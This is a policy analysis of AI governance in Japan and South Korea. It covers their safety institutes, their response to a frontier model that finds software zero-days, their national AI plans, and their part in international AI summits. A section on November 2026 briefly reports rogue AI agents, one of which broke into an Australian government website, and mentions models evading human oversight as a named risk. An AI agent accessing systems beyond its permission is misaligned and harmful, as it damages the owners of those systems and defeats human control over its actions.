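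"Safety" has no comparable history in South Korea. K-AISI opened under Yoon, and Lee Jae-myung's government, from the rival party, kept the institute and its name. Even politicians who want faster development have not rejected the word. Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party lawmaker who sponsors AI bills, told OhmyNews in September 2026 that the debate about slowing AI down did not apply to a country still building its own models. But she also said she could sympathise with the American developers' call for safeguards, and she presented her bill on training data partly as a way to help with safety checks.

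In Japan, the party that wants the country to be the easiest place to develop AI also asked for a much bigger safety institute. When Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 staff at the institute, she referred to growing anxiety about the safety of AI and, in the same instruction, asked them to ensure AI security. She used the word "trustworthy" in five of her six instructions on AI that day. That word reassures the public and helps to sell Japanese products, so the government had little need to rename J-AISI.

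Another explanation is that the word helps the institutes' standing abroad, since a small institute gains credibility if foreigners recognise it as the same kind of body as a larger one. K-AISI has a practical reason to want this recognition. Kim told ZDNet Korea that he wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat the tests. The reported opposition in Vancouver fits this explanation, as does the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper, which still called the group the "AISI international network" four months after its members had renamed it.

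The shared label does not seem to be the main reason, though, because neither institute reacted when the network itself dropped the word "safety" in December 2025. Keeping the word also does not seem to have hurt their relations with Washington, which has signed memorandums with both countries that cover industry standards, according to the Cabinet Office.

A simpler explanation is that neither country had a reason to change the name. Kyle used his institute's new name to announce the end of work on bias, and Lutnick used his to announce the end of Biden's AI policy. Ministers in Tokyo and Seoul had nothing similar to announce, so a new name would have brought some paperwork and no obvious benefit.

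### Names and mandates

The word "safety" also still describes what the two institutes do. It became a less accurate description of the British institute's work once the government limited that institute to the most serious risks.

| Institute | Word in its name | Severe risks in its remit | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Security | Weapons, cyberattacks, dangers from the models themselves | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse; no focus on bias or free speech |
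| US CAISI | Standards, Innovation | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary standards, assessing rivals' AI, opposing foreign regulation |
| J-AISI | Safety | Cyberattacks; planned tests for help with chemical and biological weapons | Bias, misinformation, certification, help for industry |
| K-AISI | Safety | Cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, in its list of risks | Everyday harms, public reports, help for companies |

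Kim's November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea shows how broad the Korean meaning of "safety" is. Speaking on the day of South Korea's university entrance exam, he warned that candidates could cheat with AI glasses that look like ordinary ones. He worried about AI agents that delete files or spend money without asking. K-AISI plans to open a website where people can report harm from AI, in early 2027 at the soonest. On 12 November, it and MSIT launched a group of 80 members of the public who will report errors and dangers. Kim also mentioned AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals, alongside AI that gets teenagers addicted, as an example of why testers need different kinds of expertise.

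This is a reasonable idea of public safety, and a Korean citizen may well get more from it than from another study of biological weapons. But it means the word "safety" in an institute's name is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk. J-AISI's evaluation guide also covers bias and fairness, which Britain removed from its institute's remit so that the institute could concentrate on the gravest dangers.

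The institutes' names are a poor guide to what officials on the two sides said about risk. In October 2025 Kim said that the leading institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats from the underlying models and towards malicious use (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He was describing a trend, and may not have welcomed it. Eight months earlier Kyle, who had just replaced "safety" with "security" in the UK institute's name, had told parliament not to forget the threats from the models themselves.

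The names do line up with how the institutes work, at least in the Cabinet Office's account. Its officials sorted foreign approaches into three models:

- Britain and the United States build up the government's own ability to test, for the sake of a technical lead.
- The EU, with France, works through law and market rules.
- Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and research communities to put safety into practice.

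Every country in the last group kept "Safety" in its institute's name, and both countries in the first group dropped it. The officials want Japan to take the best of all three groups' approaches. Their plans for J-AISI are closest to the first group's, with in-house tests of frontier models, new work on cyberattacks and security clearances to protect information. If the government carries out these plans, J-AISI will be doing much of what the British institute does, but with "Safety" still in its name.

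Kim told ZDNet Korea that K-AISI's main unsolved problem is getting access to models before release, since companies do not grant it just because testers want it. He wants to secure that access through diplomacy and new rules.

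## Frontier models as a cybersecurity threat in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws, called zero-days, in the main operating systems and web browsers and write working code to attack them. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, many of them serious, in software that much of the internet relies on, according to the Korean newspaper Asia Today. These are largely the company's own claims, but governments had good reason to take them seriously. Hospitals, banks and power companies often run the same software, and an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. Governments without access to Mythos also couldn't use it to search their own systems for flaws.

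### Japan's response in May and June

On 14 May Taira Masaaki, who leads the LDP's work on cybersecurity, gave Prime Minister Takaichi a proposal on the threat. He warned about cyberattacks using Mythos and called for stronger defences at every operator of critical infrastructure. Takaichi called finding vulnerabilities "a race against time" and said she was ordering concrete measures (Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*). Taira had also led the party team that asked in April 2024 for a law on AI models with extremely large risks.

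Four days later, officials adopted a package called Project YATA-Shield at the first meeting of ministries and agencies on AI and cyber risk. *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes it as a response to Mythos and other frontier models. According to slides from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror, because the government wants to see the threat accurately.

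The package is for operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. Half of it deals with finding and fixing flaws. The government will work with foreign governments and large technology companies, get technical support from J-AISI, and use advanced AI in its own defences. It will also ask software companies to fix flaws and write patches (Adnkronos' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026)). The other half covers warnings to operators, training, and the government's own computer systems.

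Most of this is ordinary security work. In its slides, the health ministry tells operators to apply patches promptly, starting with the greatest risks, to use several layers of defence and to prepare for incidents. Takanori Nishiyama of the security company Keeper, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026), says the principles of good security have changed little. But attacks come faster. Companies once had weeks to respond to a published flaw, and now have to assume that attackers will exploit it within hours.

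Yoichi Iida, Japan's National Cyber Director, said in August that it would be no surprise if the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation fell to a hundredth or a thousandth of what it used to be (Latif (2026), in *Japan mulls over utilizing cutting-edge AI systems to counter cyberattacks by advanced*). A 30-day window, for example, would shrink to about seven hours or 43 minutes. In either case, a hospital that installs patches once a month would be exposed for most of the month.

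The Japanese government started with finance, setting up a working group for the sector and planning to extend its early measures there to other industries. Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were trying to get access to Mythos in mid-May. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some financial institutions had access by 5 June, after talks with Washington. This was 59 days after the first organisations got access.

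### Frontier AI in Japan's two AI Basic Plans

Japan's Cabinet approved its second AI plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first, although it normally expects to revise the plan about once a year. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the government wrote the June draft with models such as Mythos in mind.

The two English texts differ sharply in how much attention they give to frontier AI.

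| | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses of "frontier AI" | 0 | 11, one of them about semiconductors |
| Main technical risks | Misjudgements, hallucinations, inappropriate output | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
| Main social risks | Bias, crime, overdependence, privacy, intellectual property, environmental burdens, disinformation | Unclear responsibility, effects on jobs |
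| Main national security risk | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously |
| Terrorism with mass-casualty weapons | No mention | One mention |
| Loss of human control | No mention | No mention |

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) uses the word "frontier" only in a promise about innovation, to "expand AI's frontier". On AI and cyberattacks, it promises little more than "appropriate measures". The second plan describes a type of attack in which an AI agent finds a system's weak points, works out how to exploit them, carries out the attack and corrects it as it goes.

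The count overstates the change, however, because it depends on the translation. The Japanese draft of 10 July, four days before the Cabinet's decision, uses the term *kōseinō AI* ("high-performance AI") nine times. The English version of the June draft, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), also used "high-performance AI". The translators then switched to "highly capable frontier AI", even in an item about chips, where it makes little sense, so they may have replaced every instance. Still, the subject is new in both languages, and the phrase clearly refers to models like Mythos.

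Of the Cabinet's ten mentions that are about models, six concern using them for defence, such as searching government systems for flaws. The other four concern evaluating the models, international governance, the need to review the law, and the models' opportunities and risks. So the Cabinet treats frontier AI as a tool more often than as a danger. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, because the ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender fix it.

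The Cabinet's plans give much less space to weapons. In the first plan, the Cabinet told the police to respond to cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that use AI. In the second, it added terrorism, including terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. That goes beyond the AI Promotion Act, which doesn't mention such weapons. But the only measure listed under this item is better handling of AI-related cyber incidents, which would do nothing to stop a chatbot from helping someone grow a pathogen.

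Neither plan covers loss of control. In the second, the Cabinet comes closest when it expresses concern about chains of malfunctions and, in a footnote, describes three ways to divide work between people and AI. A person may take part in each task, design and monitor the process, or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool. All three assume that people can choose how much control to keep. The ministers at Seoul were worried about a model that evades human oversight, which might leave people without that choice.

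### New work for J-AISI and a review of the law

The second plan gives J-AISI a larger role in security. Its new tasks include:

- evaluating frontier models in order to deter events that threaten national security
- collecting information on how good AI models are at hacking, and testing this
- gathering and sharing international information on AI vulnerabilities and incidents
- writing guidelines on the safety and security of AI, including agents

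J-AISI is also meant to help the government share information in a crisis. The Cabinet also wants a mechanism for feeding the institute's results into rules, guidelines and the work of ministries, which matters because nothing has linked those results to decisions until now. In its first plan, the Cabinet asked J-AISI to evaluate safety, "broader appropriateness" and security, without singling out the most capable models. It has since dropped that plan's promise to double the institute's staff and has given no new number.

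These tasks depend on access to the models. J-AISI can test a public model's hacking ability without asking anyone, but Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. The government could obtain it for defence, but permission to search its own systems with the model is different from permission to test the model with its safeguards off. In its plan, the Cabinet promises cooperation with developers, but developers have only the general duty to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act.

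The Cabinet also promised to "proactively and continuously review systems and related measures, including the AI Act" (the AI Promotion Act), citing the emergence of highly capable frontier AI as one reason. The first plan contained no such promise, and its review of existing rules was meant to help people put AI to use.

The promise leaves open whether the law should become stricter or looser. Elsewhere in the second plan, the Cabinet says it will review rules, including those under the Act, as part of transforming society around AI, and that it still wants Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Such a review could loosen rules as easily as tighten them. But in the plan's risk section, the Cabinet says it wants to respond "more effectively" to serious risks, and the Cabinet Office working group that presented an outline for binding duties in November was following that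 section.

Asia Today, citing the Japanese newspaper Mainichi, described a growing view in Japan that the government could not leave this risk to companies alone. An expert group had considered AI's use in cyberattacks in early 2025 and left it for further study. Officials presented a draft with penalties seven months after Mythos appeared. Given this timing, and because the group's list of risks already included weapons, it probably took a demonstrated capability to change the government's mind.

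### South Korea's talks and its own models

South Korea's MSIT held talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the government asked the companies for information about vulnerabilities. The government also planned to build its own AI models for security work. In June, K-AISI signed its memorandum with OpenAI on evaluating AI security.

Vulnerability information is useful, but less so than access to the model. If Anthropic warns Seoul about a flaw in a common web browser, Korean officials can tell companies to update. But an American AI developer is unlikely to search for flaws in software that only a Korean ministry or power company uses. Finding those flaws requires running a capable model on the software, and its owner may not want to send the code abroad.

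A Korean security model would solve this problem if it were good enough. A weaker model would still find some flaws, and it could work on secret systems without exposing them to a foreign company, but it would miss some flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. South Korea would also need to protect the model from theft, since it would have some ability to carry out attacks. The AI Basic Act might not help with this, because it doesn't apply to AI used solely for national defence or security.

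Mythos also shows a gap in the Act's safety duty for very large models. The Act reaches foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea, but a developer could choose not to offer a dangerous model to Korean customers. Someone who stole that model, or misused it in another country, could still attack a Korean hospital. It is unclear whether officials would count this as an effect on the Korean market. Japan's Act has a similar weakness, since a company that sells nothing in Japan has little reason to cooperate with the Japanese government.

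Over the summer, Kim Sung-won and his colleagues proposed a bill under which the state would designate models that threaten national security. The bill comes closer to addressing the problem, but Korean officials would still need to know what such a model could do.

### Dependence on American models

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and the US government then restricted foreign access to it. Allies therefore needed approval from both, and Japan gained access only after talks. OpenAI also kept its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of approved users, so an ally refused by Anthropic could not easily have used OpenAI's model instead.

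Taira had anticipated this, telling Jiji Press, "We must involve Big Tech" (*Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*, 2026). But involving American companies is of limited use if the US government can overrule them.

Delegates from the safety institutes discussed Mythos when they met in Seoul in July. In September, the UK AI Security Institute faced limits on its access as well. Britain has the largest of these institutes and a long record of testing American models, so it should have had the best chance of avoiding them. The limits weaken the case for Japan and South Korea to leave frontier testing to Britain and the United States, because British testers may not have access to every model either. They also mean hiring 200 people for J-AISI wouldn't guarantee access to frontier models.

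In its second plan, Japan's Cabinet calls its answer "AI Sovereignty". It wants Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and to be able to choose between models. In the June draft, it listed computing, data platforms and applications among the things that should become more autonomous in government, defence and critical infrastructure. By July it had added models. There is no public explanation for the change, so it is unclear whether it was related to Mythos.

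Using several models protects Japan if one company raises its prices, fails or withdraws, but offers less protection against US government decisions if all the best security models are American. The Cabinet is also putting most of its effort into AI for particular industries and for robots, where Japan has good data and strong manufacturers. That is a sensible commercial strategy for a country well behind on frontier models, but it is unlikely to produce a Japanese model comparable to Mythos.

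Japan's cyber defences are coming to rely more on such models. In August Iida called Japan's use of sophisticated AI in cyber defence "inevitable". On 1 October the government gained the power to take "active cyber defense" measures to prevent serious attacks before they happen. Iida wanted more of this work automated, with people making the final decisions. If the models used are American, a policy change in Washington could affect Japanese operations while they are under way.

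In November, five months after Japan got access to Mythos, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms* reported that the government would seek early data on software flaws from American AI companies. South Korea had made a similar request. Access to Mythos evidently hadn't given Japan everything that the model's developer and other users knew.

### The November attacks, rogue agents and calls to slow down

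On 6 November, Japan announced an emergency cybersecurity package after intruders broke into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies and client data leaked (Associated Press, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). The package, worth about $63 million, includes a team that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities, along with better threat intelligence and faster incident response (Ofonagoro, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) also mentions AI and cyber rescue teams.

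These attacks may not be the danger that Mythos had foreshadowed. Intruders were stealing client data long before 2026, and the new thefts do not prove that a frontier model helped them. The package makes sense whether or not one did.

Incidents with rogue agents are a different problem, because the AI itself accesses systems it should not. In one case, which OpenAI reported to Canberra in September, an agent broke into an Australian government website. Neither Tokyo nor Seoul appears to have announced a policy in response to these incidents or taken an official position on American developers' calls to slow down.

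In September, the science minister, Bae, and the lawmaker Kim Hyun both rejected the idea of slowing AI development in South Korea. Kim's reason was that the country is still building its own models. But if only the leading American developers slowed down, Korean companies would have time to catch up. South Korea would lose out only if the slowdown also covered developers that are behind, or if it delayed tools that Korean customers wanted.

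Japanese ministers seem to have said less. In its second plan, which came out before most of the calls to slow down, the Cabinet urged government and industry to adopt agents faster. The main new Japanese proposal since then, the working group's November outline, is about misuse. An agent that breaks into a website without anyone intending an attack doesn't fit that category well. The outline wasn't drafted for such cases, but it could still help, since a developer that has to test its model and report to the government might notice the behaviour.

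South Korea had planned for something closer to this problem before the incidents, when its AI strategy committee requested measures on agents in February. Kim Hyun's bill on agents followed in the summer. If the measures and the bill both go ahead, South Korea will have done more than Japan about rogue agents, although Japan did more about Mythos.

### The Seoul agenda or national cyber defence

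A government defends itself against cyberattacks mainly by making its own systems harder to break into. It can do this without knowing how an attacker's model was trained or deciding whether the developer should have released it. At Seoul, by contrast, AI companies promised to check their own models for severe dangers and hold back any that posed too high a risk. The two approaches overlap when a government tests models or regulates their developers.

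One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a measure would also help against a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

| Measure | Cyberattacks | Help with weapons | Evasion of human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches, warnings and training | Yes | No | A little, by making systems harder for an agent to enter |
| Access to Mythos for defenders | Yes | No | A little, for the same reason |
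| Vulnerability information from developers | Yes | No | A little, for the same reason |
| South Korea's own security models | Yes | No | A little, for the same reason |
| J-AISI's evaluations of frontier models | Yes | Yes, under its April roadmap | Not in its plans |
| Japan's outline for binding duties | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |

Most of what both governments did about Mythos was national cyber defence, shown in the first four rows. This was the obvious first step, since a government can start fixing problems such as a hospital's unpatched computers right away.

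The last two rows list Japanese steps that revive part of the Seoul agenda. The ministers at Seoul accepted a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models, and Japan is now considering a binding one. J-AISI also plans to test whether models can help with weapons, a risk the ministers had singled out. Japan took up both after a model alarmed the government, and there is little sign that officials were thinking of Seoul. In the second plan, the Cabinet mentions the Hiroshima process several times but never the Seoul summit.

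If Japan passes a law that makes developers test for dangerous capabilities, it will matter little whether the idea came from Seoul or from Mythos, except that the origin affects which dangers the law covers. Mythos caused fear because of how people might misuse it, and Japan's proposals address the same danger. The other half of the ministers' statement concerns models that act against people's wishes. No event has drawn comparable attention to that danger in Tokyo, even after the incidents of 2026.

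## Japan and South Korea at the Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments held two more AI summits before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Japan and South Korea signed the final text at both. Neither text mentions weapons or models that evade human control, and there is no sign that either government asked the hosts to include them. South Korea planned to use the Paris summit to seek leadership of the network of safety institutes. Japan wants to host a summit.

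### The Paris statement

France hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, better jobs and a smaller environmental burden. The signatories also announced a platform for "public interest" AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

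The Paris summit statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they promise to keep addressing is AI's risk to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

A month before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed continued progress on key safety commitments as one of three tests of success. The Paris statement fails that test. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a move away from "an exclusive focus on safety" towards adoption of AI. This slightly overstates the change, because the leaders at Seoul had already put innovation and inclusion beside safety. The larger drop in attention to safety is from the Seoul ministers' statement, which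 had named specific severe risks.

### Who went to Paris and what they said

President Yoon could not attend the Paris summit because the National Assembly had impeached him in December 2024. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, led the Korean delegation, which included Ko Hak-soo, the head of the privacy regulator. The Korea Times reported before the summit that the chief executive of Naver and the chief technology officer of Samsung Electronics would also attend, and that the organisers had invited Bae Kyung-hoon, then president of LG AI Research. A year later Bae, by then science minister, led the Korean delegation to New Delhi.

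Yoo spoke about AI's electricity use in a session that GGGI, a Seoul-based intergovernmental body for green growth, calls "Scaling a Competitive and Sustainable AI Ecosystem Worldwide". He said the world's AI systems already used about as much power as a whole country, and that the figure could rise tenfold. He offered South Korea's plan for low-power AI chips as a solution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. He presented the AI Basic Act, then six weeks old, as one of several policies for "sustainable" AI, along with a new computing centre and AI lessons in schools. The newspaper's account of his speech and meetings does not mention weapons, loss of control or the Act's duty for very large models.

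On 4 February, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) reported that the country's minister would propose at Paris that South Korea take over leadership of the ten-member network from the United States. Because one of the network's three lines of work was assessing the risks of advanced AI systems, its leader would have had some say over how governments study frontier risk. South Korea's offer to do this work is better evidence of its intentions than its signature on a summit statement.

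The bid failed, and Britain later took over coordinating the network. According to slides by Korea AISI, the choice of chair remained open from the Paris summit until July. It is unclear how hard the minister pressed the idea in Paris. He had more than one reason to want the job, which he described as a way for South Korea to take a bigger part in debates on AI governance. In the same interview he talked about expanding discussions with Japan, but these concerned a proposed Asia-Pacific forum on innovation rather than safety.

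MLex's *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings* reported a South Korean regulator's view that support for innovation had dominated the Paris summit. This view doesn't show whether the regulator regretted that emphasis.

Japan's part is much harder to trace. *AI Diplomacy*, a Ministry of Foreign Affairs page on Japan's summit record, states that Japan "actively participated" in all four AI summits but names no delegate for Paris. The most relevant event with a Japanese link was a small official side event on 11 February, hosted by Inria, a French public research institute. Researchers there presented the results of SAFE, a project of the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025), from the Japanese state research institute NICT, gives the event's title as "Science and Technology Initiatives to Foster Cooperation... Time for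 Action". Experts therefore presented some Japanese-backed safety research at the summit, but it was one subject among several.

The Japanese government put far more effort into the Hiroshima Friends Group meeting in Tokyo two weeks later. About 40 countries sent representatives, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru sent a video, and several ministers and vice-ministers took part. This suggests that Tokyo regarded the Hiroshima process as its main channel on AI governance and the summit series as other countries' project.

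### The price of signing without Washington and London

Nine of the eleven signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration also signed the Paris summit statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. By signing, Japan and South Korea differed from the United States, their most important ally, three weeks after President Trump took office.

Signing the statement seems to have done almost no harm to South Korea's relations with the United States. During the summit Yoo met Lynn Parker of the White House science office to review cooperation, and The Asia Business Daily reported no friction. The two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that October. The statement was not binding, and Canada, Germany, Italy, Australia and Singapore had also signed it. Refusing would have drawn more attention and offended France and India for no obvious purpose.

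The United States and Britain also gave different reasons for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance wanted international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangles it", as VOV World (2025) quoted him. The British government complained of too little clarity on global governance and cited national security, according to Tech Monitor. Its spokesperson added only that Britain would sign what was in its national interest, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. The Asia Business Daily's explanation was that both countries saw the text as regulation, which fits Vance's remarks better than Britain's stated reasons.

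The signatures are hard to interpret because a government worried about frontier risk might have signed because the statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, or refused because it did little else to address that risk. Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have added a public reservation about the missing risks when it signed.

### The New Delhi declaration

Japan and South Korea both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration. The United States, the United Kingdom and China did too, so neither country had to choose sides. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Japan's foreign ministry counted 91 on 25 February, so one more must have joined later.

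The endorsers reached that unanimity by agreeing to a text with very little substance. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", or mention Bletchley or Seoul. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers note that it "remains important" to understand "the potential security aspects", and they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures". They use the word "voluntary" ten times. The most practical item is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. It could hold tests for dangerous capabilities, but the endorsers did not ask for them in the declaration.

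The Japanese foreign ministry's summary translates the heading using *anzen*, the ordinary word for safety, which makes the declaration sound slightly closer to the earlier summits than it does in English.

| | Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
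| United States and United Kingdom | Both signed | Neither signed | Both signed |
| China | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Named as a severe risk | No mention | No mention |
| Models that evade human oversight | Named as a severe risk | No mention | No mention |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Plan to develop proposals | No mention | No mention |
| Risk that the text does name | The two above | Information integrity | None, only "security aspects" |

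Iran, Russia, Cuba and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Because they could all accept the text, endorsing it is almost no evidence of what a government believes. The speeches matter more here.

### Takaichi's message and Bae's meetings

Prime Minister Takaichi spoke by video at the New Delhi summit's leaders' session on 19 February, as Kishida had at Seoul. Takaichi (2026), in *AI Impact Summit Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*, wanted countries to share an ecosystem that minimises AI's risks, "including those related to information security". She named no other risk. Kishida's only example at Seoul was disinformation, and neither leader mentioned weapons or loss of control.

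Most of Takaichi's message was about trust and partners in the developing world. She announced that an Indian AI company had joined the supporters of the Hiroshima process, and invited ministers from the Friends Group to Tokyo the following month. She said Japan would work with India, ASEAN countries, Africa and Central Asia on models that reflect local languages, on training and, last on the list, on "ensuring the safety of AI". Unlike Kishida at Seoul, she did not mention Japan's safety institute, although two months earlier she had told her ministers to expand it to 200 people. She called AI the pillar of her growth strategy and promised to promote investment, but gave no figure.

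South Korea sent Bae, who had been promoted to deputy prime minister. The Korea Times (2026) reported that before leaving, he presented the trip as an opportunity for the country to shape how the world governs AI, and cited the Seoul summit and an APEC AI initiative as earlier steps. He used the Seoul summit as a diplomatic credential and did not refer to what governments had agreed there. He planned to talk about chips, AI in healthcare, manufacturing and schools, and an "AI basic society" in which everyone has access to AI's benefits.

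In New Delhi, South Korea's science minister described the country's experience of putting the AI Basic Act into practice, according to IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026), which drew on the science ministry's account. The Act had taken effect four weeks earlier, and the government had claimed that no existing model met the criteria for the Act's frontier duty. The summit would have been an obvious place to explain that duty to other governments, but IANS's summary mentions only misinformation "and other hazardous effects".

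Bae also met Dario Amodei of Anthropic to discuss "cooperation in the AI industry". When Amodei visited Tokyo four months earlier, Japan's institute reached an agreement with Anthropic on evaluating models. Officials may have talked about safety in New Delhi too, but the ministry did not publicise any such discussion.

The next day Bae and Singapore's government co-chaired the council of GPAI, which has 44 member countries. He asked it to "seek responsible use and generate tangible outcomes". He also met Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to discuss how to carry out the Technology Prosperity Deal, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026).

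South Korea promoted its chips, infrastructure and finished AI law, and used both summits to meet American officials. Japan promoted the Hiroshima process and help for poorer countries. Its internal affairs ministry co-hosted a session in New Delhi on the OECD reporting framework, which was the closest either government came to holding a side event on developers' safety practices. Neither country appears to have announced new funding for safety research at either summit.

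### What became of the thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready to discuss in Paris. They missed that deadline. Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean government commented publicly on this, and the Paris statement does not mention the plan.

South Korea had a particular reason to raise risk thresholds in Paris, because Naver and Samsung had promised to set their own by that summit. Senior executives from both companies were expected there with the minister. He could have asked them, or the other governments, what level of risk is unacceptable, even if nobody had an answer yet.

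By the New Delhi summit, the series had dropped the task of setting a limit on dangerous capabilities. Technical work continues in the network of institutes, where testers can at least agree on how to measure those capabilities. The compute threshold in South Korean law doesn't replace such a limit, because it only helps decide which developers have duties. More than one country would also need to adopt the limit, since a developer that finds one government's limit too strict can release its model elsewhere.

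### Plans for a summit in Japan

On 19 December 2025, at the same meeting where she set the target for the safety institute, Takaichi had first told government agencies to work towards an AI summit in Japan. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported that officials and researchers at the summit would discuss issues such as the risks of AI. At the December meeting she also called for a "counteroffensive" in AI and promised more than 1 trillion yen for AI measures, so the summit was also part of a push for national strength.

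In New Delhi she told the other governments that Japan intended to host "at the earliest opportunity". She gave no date.

Since then the Japanese government has said more about dangerous models in its joint statements than it did at either summit. On 1 April 2026 Takaichi and President Macron issued a joint statement on AI in which Macron supported her plan to host. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, the two leaders stressed the need for closer cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models. The wording was very general, but the statement came six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the interest in risks from models began before that announcement.

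Japan's language became more specific after Mythos. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in July, the Japanese delegate, Parliamentary Vice-Minister Onishi, argued that high-performance AI was making existing risks more complex and serious, citing misinformation, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, and cyberattacks (Japan's foreign ministry). He also raised the plan for an early summit in Japan.

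The same month, Takaichi and Modi agreed that frontier AI's advanced cyber capabilities strengthen defenders but also create a risk of misuse, according to the ministry's summary of the India statement. The final text of the summit India had hosted five months earlier did not contain the word "risk". The Week (2026) reported that Modi welcomed Japan's plan to host a summit. The two leaders also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons.

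If Japan hosts the summit, these statements are the best available guide to its agenda, which would almost certainly include cyberattacks. It might also include weapons, since the government has started to write them into domestic plans, but no Japanese official has yet connected them with the summit. Loss of control does not appear in any of these statements.

South Korea does not appear to have said whether it wants another turn as host, or what it would like Japan's summit to discuss.

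## Whether hosting AI summits showed concern about frontier risk or a search for status

South Korea hosted or chaired four international meetings that dealt with AI between May 2024 and November 2025. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process while chairing the G7 in 2023 and later opened a centre for AI experts in Tokyo. Its prime minister now wants to host a summit too. These efforts could mean both governments take dangerous models seriously, but countries also host summits to raise their standing, and South Korea had done so on several unrelated subjects before AI.

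### The status argument

A mid-sized country can rarely get its way through military or economic pressure, but it can host summits. The host influences what is discussed, calls ministers together beforehand and can present its own laws as a model. Draudt-Véjares (2025), in *South Korea's APEC Moment*, says hosting gives such countries "unique agenda-setting opportunities".

Hosts also want status. Ayhan (2019), in *Rethinking Korea's middle power diplomacy as a nation branding project*, argues that South Korean governments promoted a "middle power" identity to overcome the "Korea discount", foreigners' tendency to undervalue the country, and to raise its international status. They expected higher status to help them shape the region. Chatham House (2016) traces the idea through three presidents, Roh Moo-hyun, Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye, who came from both main political camps, so the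 ambition doesn't depend on which camp is in office.

Snyder writes in *Challenges and Benefits of South Korea's Middle Power Aspirations* that South Korea made a concerted effort to host international forums between 2010 and 2013. It hosted the G20 in 2010, a forum on foreign aid in 2011 and a nuclear security summit in 2012, and planned a conference on cyberspace for 2013 (the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Governance and Middle Powers* lists the last three). Because these events covered such different subjects, the subject of any one summit is weak evidence of what the host worries about. On this view, AI was just the subject that drew world leaders in 2023 and 2024.

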